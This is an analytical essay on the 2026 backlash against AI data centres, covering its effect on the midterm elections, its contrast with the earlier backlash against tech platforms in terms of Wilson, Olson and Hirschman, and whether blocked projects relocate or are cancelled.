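The case is weaker in Michigan. El-Sayed beat Mike Rogers, a Republican who in August had backed a one-year moratorium, so a voter who disliked data centres had less reason to choose between them on that issue. Rogers had also lost the state's 2024 Senate race very narrowly, in a much better year for Republicans.

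Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after campaigning for a harder line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio, though, both nominees had proposed a moratorium. Byron Donalds, a Republican who promised restrictions, won the governorship of Florida. Abbott, who lost, and Shapiro, who won, had both become more sceptical of data centres before the election.

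### How much did voters care?

Many commentators thought the issue had mattered a great deal. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races. In exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported. Other polls suggest that hardly anyone cared most about them:

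| Pollster | When | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit poll | November 2026 | Data centres were a crucial or major factor | More than half |
| NBC News | October 2026 | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | After the midterms | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |
| Gallup | January–July 2026 | Technology is the most important problem | 1% in April, under 0.5% in other months |

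These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but can choose only one as the most important. Cygnal, a Republican firm, also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. People put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, but they can want a crackdown without basing their vote on it.

Gallup's question probably understates the effect, because people answer it in their own words. Someone angry that a data centre has raised their electricity bill would most likely mention the cost of living, as 8% to 15% of respondents did each month. The series in Gallup (2026) also stops in July, before most of the advertising. But even in October, only 3% of NBC's respondents chose data centres from a list, and many of them would have voted Democratic anyway. If a fifth of that 3% switched from the Republican to the Democrat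 because of data centres, they would make up 0.6% of all voters and change the gap between the candidates by 1.2 points, enough to decide only a very close race.

The exit polls also give a reason to doubt that many people switched. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but it doesn't follow that the opposition benefited the party, as CBS says it did. Opponents were a large majority of all voters, and in a year this good for Democrats, almost any group that large would have mostly voted for them.

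The national swing had other likely causes. Trump was unpopular on many issues, and PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, found young people less willing to back House Republicans than they had been to back Trump in 2024. Data centres do not obviously explain that shift, because young voters were less opposed to local data centres than older voters in at least one poll that summer.

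Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost had records strongly in favour of AI. This is weak evidence that data centres changed how people voted, because the article did not report how many winning Republicans had similar records. If most of them did, the losers were just typical Republicans in competitive seats.

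Climate Power's figures come from a survey by Hart Research, in which voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats to Republicans on data centres by 21 points. Neither party had an advantage in August. The issue may have persuaded people to support Democrats, or people who had decided to vote Democratic for other reasons may have come to prefer the party on this issue too.

Reason cited an analysis in which Democrats who ran adverts about data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the message failed, because campaigns spend most on advertising in close races. Reason suggested another explanation, that Republicans had also turned against data centres and left Democrats with little to attack.

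The day after the election, Hashim judged that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. That seems right on the present evidence, though AI may have had an indirect effect. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argued in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI probably touched on issues that did determine votes, such as the economy and corruption. Data centres were a convenient example of both, since a candidate could describe a rich company getting a tax break while its neighbours' bills went up. But voters were angry about prices and about Trump for many other reasons, and would have been even if no new data centres had been built.

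### What a proper test would compare

Democrats of every kind won in November, so counting the winners who campaigned against data centres doesn't show whether the issue changed votes. To test that, researchers could match precincts near a proposed data centre with others that had similar past results, incomes and electricity prices, and compare how far each moved towards the Democrats between 2022 and 2026.

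Ohio allows an even better comparison, because its voters chose a senator and a governor on the same ballot. Brown and Husted had very different records on data centres, while both candidates for governor, Amy Acton and Vivek Ramaswamy, proposed a moratorium. If the issue changed votes, Brown should have done better relative to Acton in places with a data centre dispute than in the rest of the state. This comparison would largely remove the effects of the national swing, which helped both Democrats, and of Brown's general popularity, which helped him everywhere.

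A survey that followed the same people through the campaign could test whether data centres changed how individuals voted. Researchers would compare people who voted Republican in 2024 and had the same opinion of Trump and the economy in early 2026, but different views of data centres. If those who opposed data centres were no more likely than the others to switch to a Democrat, the issue probably changed few votes.

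In local elections, the natural comparison is between officials who voted for a data centre project and those on the same council who voted against it. If voters removed only the supporters, a general dislike of incumbents would be unlikely to explain the result.

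## How does this backlash differ from the earlier one?

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, could remove the officials who had approved a Meta data centre, whereas Facebook's users never had a vote on what the company did with their data. This may explain why the two backlashes went so differently. The platforms took a little privacy from each of a very large number of people, most of whom valued the service. A data centre places visible burdens on its neighbours, who can attend a hearing or vote.

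The explanation is useful for comparing fights over data with fights over buildings, but less useful for distinguishing the platform era from the AI era, because people fought over buildings in both.

### The two compared

| | Anger at the platforms | Backlash against data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Lost privacy and weak competition, mostly out of sight; harm to children | A large building, noise and exhaust nearby; higher electricity bills |
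| Who bears it | Users everywhere, usually a little each | Neighbours heavily, ratepayers a little each |
| Who benefits | The same users, advertisers and the company | AI users everywhere, the company, the landowner and often the county budget |
| Can a person avoid it? | Partly, by leaving the service | Hardly, except by moving house |
| Who can stop it? | Judges, federal and European regulators, state attorneys general | Councils and local voters, sometimes governors and judges |
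| Who joined in? | Privacy and consumer groups, rival companies, both parties | Residents, farmers, environmental groups, both parties |
| Remedy sought | Fines, break-ups, limits on data and design | Refusals, moratoria, distance from homes, higher charges |
| Time to a result | Usually years | Often months, though lawsuits take longer |

People who live near a data centre can see it and sometimes hear it, whereas Facebook users couldn't see Aleksandr Kogan's app collecting their friends' data. The effect on electricity bills is only partly visible, because customers see the total but not how much data centres added to it.

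Both backlashes attracted Republicans and Democrats. The founder of Conserve Ohio, which wants a constitutional ban on large data centres, said at least 65% of its volunteers were longtime Republicans, according to Kump's *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (2026). But many Republicans wanted Facebook to remove fewer posts while many Democrats wanted it to remove more, so no law could satisfy both. By contrast, people who oppose a data centre can all vote to refuse it, whether they object to tax breaks, its effect on wells or AI itself.

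It is also easy to check that a company has not built something. By contrast, Meta and the Federal Trade Commission were still arguing in November 2026 over who enforces a 2019 privacy settlement.

Local governments can act quickly. Moratoria typically last from 45 days to a year while officials write new rules, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026). Tucson's council voted against Project Blue two months after the county approved it. By contrast, the federal government's search case against Google has lasted more than six years.

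States can, however, take away local governments' power over data centres. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that reduces local control, but New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill, Fortune (2026) reported. Hood County, Texas, dropped a proposed six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene. Developers have also sued Saline Township in Michigan and Chatham County in North Carolina to overturn zoning decisions.

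### Wilson on concentrated and diffuse costs

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, argued in *Political Organizations* (1973) that the politics of a policy depends on how widely its costs and benefits are spread. A general tax has a diffuse cost, while a highway that destroys one community has a concentrated one. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, sets out the four combinations, which look roughly like this:

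| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A few people pay | Two organised sides fight, like unions and employers | A crisis or a determined leader has to create the pressure, as with car safety laws |
| Many people pay | The beneficiaries often get their way quietly, as with a subsidy for one product | Organised groups have little reason to fight, as with social security |

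A privacy law would help a great many users slightly and cost a few companies a lot. Those companies have a strong reason to lobby against it, and Wilson thought such laws needed a dramatic event or an unusual leader to overcome that resistance. The Cambridge Analytica scandal was such an event, and California had such a leader in Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who spent about $3 million to get a privacy measure onto the state's 2018 ballot. He withdrew it when the legislature passed a similar law. Congress passed no general privacy law in the years after the scandal.

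The fight over a proposed data centre is closer to one between unions and employers, because the developer and the landowner stand to gain a lot and the neighbours to lose a lot. Wilson expected both sides in such fights to look for allies, appeal to the courts and keep trying to reopen the settlement. Residents and developers did all of this in the dispute over the Digital Gateway in Virginia.

Virginia's sales tax exemption was a subsidy that drew little attention at first. Five companies received most of the benefit, while the whole state shared a cost that grew for more than a decade before it became a major political dispute. By 2026 the distribution of costs had not changed much, but far more people had noticed it.

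One weakness of Wilson's scheme, as Gustavsson pointed out, is that what counts as a cost depends on the starting point. In May 2026 hundreds of people opposed Project Stratos, a data centre backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary, in Box Elder County, Utah. The three county commissioners approved it, and one said, "everybody has property rights", according to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026). Wilson's scheme describes this fight well, but it can't be used to decide who is right. Refusing the project imposes a concentrated cost on the owners if they are entitled to build, while approving it imposes one on the neighbours if they are entitled to quiet and clean air.

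### Olson on why large groups seldom organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) explained why people with a shared interest so often do nothing about it. Each member of a large group benefits from a success whether or not they helped, and one person's effort makes no noticeable difference. Self-interested people will therefore leave the work to others, even when they all agree on the goal, unless someone compels them or rewards them separately for taking part. A small group may do better because each member has more at stake and more influence, though Olson thought even small groups usually did too little.

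The difference can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a Facebook user would pay $50 to get some privacy back, and a weekend of campaigning raises the chance of a better law by one in a million. The weekend is worth a two-hundredth of a cent to that user. If a homeowner expects a data centre to take $40,000 off the value of the house, and a weekend of knocking on doors raises the chance of a refusal by one percentage point, that weekend is worth $400 to the homeowner.

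Most people probably had little at stake in the Cambridge Analytica scandal too. Facebook's record $5 billion fine came to about $57 for each of the 87 million people whose data the app may have collected, and the money went to the government.

Higher electricity bills became one of the main complaints about data centres, although Olson's reasoning suggests they should produce about as little organised protest as lost privacy. He listed taxpayers and consumers among the large unorganised groups "who suffer in silence", and a PJM household that pays an extra $9 a month has no good reason to spend its evenings at utility hearings. Bills became an issue anyway, partly because neighbours who had already organised over land or noise could use them to win over the rest of the town. Candidates for office also had their own reasons to raise the subject.

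Olson's theory also allows for wide support when taking part requires almost no effort. In a footnote, he observed that many people hardly notice the effort of voting or signing a petition, so they may do either without weighing it up. This fits the one-sided ballot results of November 2026 and the half-million signatures against a project in Tennessee. It also fits California's vote in November 2020, when 56% of voters approved a stronger privacy law. Many other Americans might have done the same if a privacy measure had been on their ballot.

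### Hirschman on exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a company or other organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. An easy exit tends to weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality and would complain the loudest are often the first to leave. People use voice more when they can't leave, or when loyalty makes them want to stay.

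Facebook users could partly leave the platform. In a Pew survey a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, about a quarter of Facebook's American users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year. Many probably kept their accounts because their friends and family were still there, and leaving could not recover data the company had already shared. But the option to leave gave angry users an alternative to campaigning, and the company could point to it when answering critics.

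Someone who lives beside a proposed data centre can sell the house, but will get a lower price if buyers dislike data centres too. Households can't switch to another company's power lines, and giving up ChatGPT doesn't lower the capacity charge for a household on the PJM grid. Speaking out is the only practical response for all these people, and many residents are attached enough to their town or farm to prefer it to moving away.

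Developers can leave before they have built anything, so a town that opposes a data centre successfully may only send the company elsewhere.

### Cases that fit badly

Neighbours already had power over technology companies before the AI boom when those companies needed a particular piece of land. The platform-era fight over Amazon's planned headquarters in Queens went much like a data centre dispute. An opponent stood to gain a veto over part of the plan, and Amazon withdrew even though most New York voters were in favour. Olson's theory suggests that their support didn't save the project because they were spread across the state, and few of the people who would have filled the 25,000 jobs could have known they would be hired. Google's abandoned Berlin campus fits the same pattern.

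The original explanation accounts less well for Meta's child-safety settlement. Families across the country blamed the company's apps for harming their children, and no town council could do anything about it, yet the states won billions of dollars in payments and limits on how teenagers use the apps. One reason is that a widely scattered harm can still be severe. A parent whose child has developed an eating disorder has far more at stake than someone whose list of liked pages ended up with a political consultant.

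The parents also didn't have to organise themselves. State attorneys general have staff, legal powers and elections to win, so they could bring a case on behalf of millions of people who had contributed nothing to it. The settlement still came almost five years after Frances Haugen's disclosures. A scattered group can win if an official has both the power and a reason to act, but it usually waits much longer than the neighbours of a building site.

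Other opponents have no data centre nearby. CoStar reported that the nationwide protests of 18 July 2026 drew thousands of people to at least 142 places. The organiser, Humans First, objected to an "unaccountable" buildout and to an infringement of citizens' liberty. Some protesters may well have lived near a site, but noise and falling house prices can't explain a protest across 42 states.

Many of these people may care about AI itself and fight over land use because they have no better way to influence it. Lila Shroff made this point in The Atlantic, according to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*. Opponents may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude models, but they can speak at a council meeting. In Hirschman's terms, people who have no "exit" from AI's effects on their jobs are using their "voice" where officials have to listen.

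Olson's theory can accommodate some of them too. He noted that people might rationally join a very large movement if they thought the benefit was close to infinite, because even a tiny share would justify the effort, though he doubted this was the best way to explain such movements. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone might reason like this, but most opponents give much more ordinary reasons.

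These cases suggest that people win quickly when a company needs permission to use a particular site, whatever else they are angry about. When the harm comes from software, they usually have to wait for a regulator, prosecutor or judge to act.

### Do blocked projects move, shrink or die?

Developers often move when they face organized resistance. They "don't stop building: They relocate," according to Professor Daniel Aldrich in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*. His view is informed by his research on disputes over nuclear plants, dams and airports, but it isn't based on a count of data centres. Tract, for example, withdrew a project near Phoenix, and its replacement was going ahead when NewsNation's *Cities starting to push back against data centers* reported on it. Exponent found that several large projects on Data Center Watch's first list of blocked projects also had a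 similar proposal nearby, and that no local group had opposed them.

Opposition can also change a project without moving it. Project Blue switched to air cooling after Tucson refused to annex the site. But concessions do not always win approval. The developer of La Osa, an energy and data centre project in Pinal County, Arizona, proposed to cut its size by 80%, limit its fresh water use to 600 acre-feet a year and pay for energy infrastructure. The county board still rejected the rezoning four to one in August 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Hart.

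Some projects are cancelled, at least on their original site. A Virginia appeals court upheld the decision to void the Digital Gateway's rezoning, and in July 2026 QTS terminated the project and withdrew its appeal to the state's highest court (All Virginia News, *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future*, 2026). The appeals court left the county's broader land-use plan for the area in place, so another developer could still apply to build there.

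A data centre project ends more clearly when its site goes to housing. A developer in Clayton County, near Atlanta, switched a site to housing in August 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026). Amazon dropped four planned data centres in Northern Virginia, and the land will now be used for homes and other buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. Amazon may still put the same servers elsewhere.

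The reason a project was cancelled can also be unclear. Energy Storage Solutions dropped a $19.2 billion campus in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, after residents objected and the county discussed a two-year moratorium, but TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026) also cites delays and worried investors.

Opponents have a fair chance of stopping a data centre project locally. TIP Strategies (2026), an economic development consultancy, estimates that about 40% of contested projects were cancelled. That may be too high, because disputes that don't lead to a cancellation are harder to find.

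The effect on the industry's total capacity is much smaller so far. Local opposition led to the cancellation of 25 projects totalling at least 4.7 gigawatts in 2025, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. That equalled about 7% of the capacity under construction in North America, which the property firm JLL put at more than 66 gigawatts, according to Orion Investment Real Estate's *Data center developers overhaul strategies as community backlash stalls Arizona projects*.

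This comparison doesn't measure how much opponents reduced construction. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data centre operators, points out that projects are usually cancelled while the developer is still buying land or seeking permission, before any physical work. The projects cancelled in 2025 would mostly have opened years later, and some would have failed anyway for lack of money, power or customers.

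Whether a local refusal reduces the total number of data centres built depends on what the industry is short of. If it lacks chips or turbines, turning down a project in one town leaves more of them for another. If it lacks sites with a power supply and a willing council, each refusal does more to limit construction. JLL's report describes winning over local communities as the industry's biggest obstacle, and a Phoenix lawyer who represents developers called approvals "infinitely harder" than a year earlier. GlobeSt (2026) reported that Microsoft also warned investors about "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" in an October 2025 filing.

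Morgan Stanley's analysts expect the opposition to raise costs, lengthen timelines and spread projects around the country, according to CoStar. Together, these effects could be significant even without many outright bans. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* cites the Luddites as a backlash that failed and nuclear power as a technology that protest helped to slow. It also notes that investors have kept putting money into AI.

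When developers move a project, different people have to live beside it. CoStar reported that developers are turning to rural areas in states such as Idaho, Louisiana and Indiana, and to industrial cities that want the business, such as Vernon in California. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) matched 2,191 projects to records of 603 local moratoria and other restrictions. Places with no recorded opposition tended to have less local news coverage, and Miklian suggests that people who hear about a project from local media resist it more successfully.

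That is plausible, but researchers are also likely to miss protests in towns without reporters. If Miklian is right, refusals may push data centres towards communities less able to refuse them. In his 2008 book *Site Fights*, Aldrich similarly found that governments tended to put unwanted facilities where civil society was weak.

### Does the backlash do more harm than good?

*The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It*, published in the conservative Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal, considers the whole backlash a mistake. It groups data centres with driverless taxis as useful technology that the public has been frightened into opposing. It estimates that data centres use about 0.04% of America's fresh water and proposes deregulation to meet the demand for electricity. The article puts much of the blame on AI executives for predicting mass unemployment, and expects the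 backlash to reduce growth and human well-being.

A national figure for water use doesn't address the concerns of people who live in a dry county or near unfiltered gas turbines. The article also concedes that the long-run effect on jobs appears to be negligible, so a county has little reason to accept a data centre without a good property tax deal.

Critics can make a better argument from Olson's theory. If a data centre helps make AI slightly cheaper for millions of people, none of them will go to a county hearing to support it. The neighbours will go to oppose it, and the council may then refuse a project whose total benefits exceed its costs. Each council can decide sensibly for its own residents and the country can still end up with too few data centres.

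But the companies that sell AI to those millions can speak for the industry, and they have plenty of money to do so. A Brookings commentary reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates, started with $140 million, including $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It argues that the underlying issue is whether democratic institutions or a few executives control AI. In the platform era, it says, a handful of companies made decisions that affected everyone and answered to almost nobody.

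This is a good reason to want laws on AI, but a county zoning board is a poor substitute for them. A council can refuse a building, but it can't require a safety test or protect anyone's personal data, and the company may then run the same model from another state. The local veto is better suited to local harms such as fan noise, because the people who vote are also the people affected.

The critics' case also weakens if most blocked projects move elsewhere. The country then loses some time and money, but most of the investment still happens, and opponents have slowed AI very little. The backlash can do the damage to growth that City Journal warns of, or slow AI as much as some opponents hope, only if many projects are cancelled permanently.

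A county that refuses a data centre because of its noise, exhaust or effect on electricity costs may just send it to the next county. A statewide condition, such as a rule requiring pollution controls on dirty turbines, would apply in both. The developer could still move to another state, but it would have to find power and a willing community there too.
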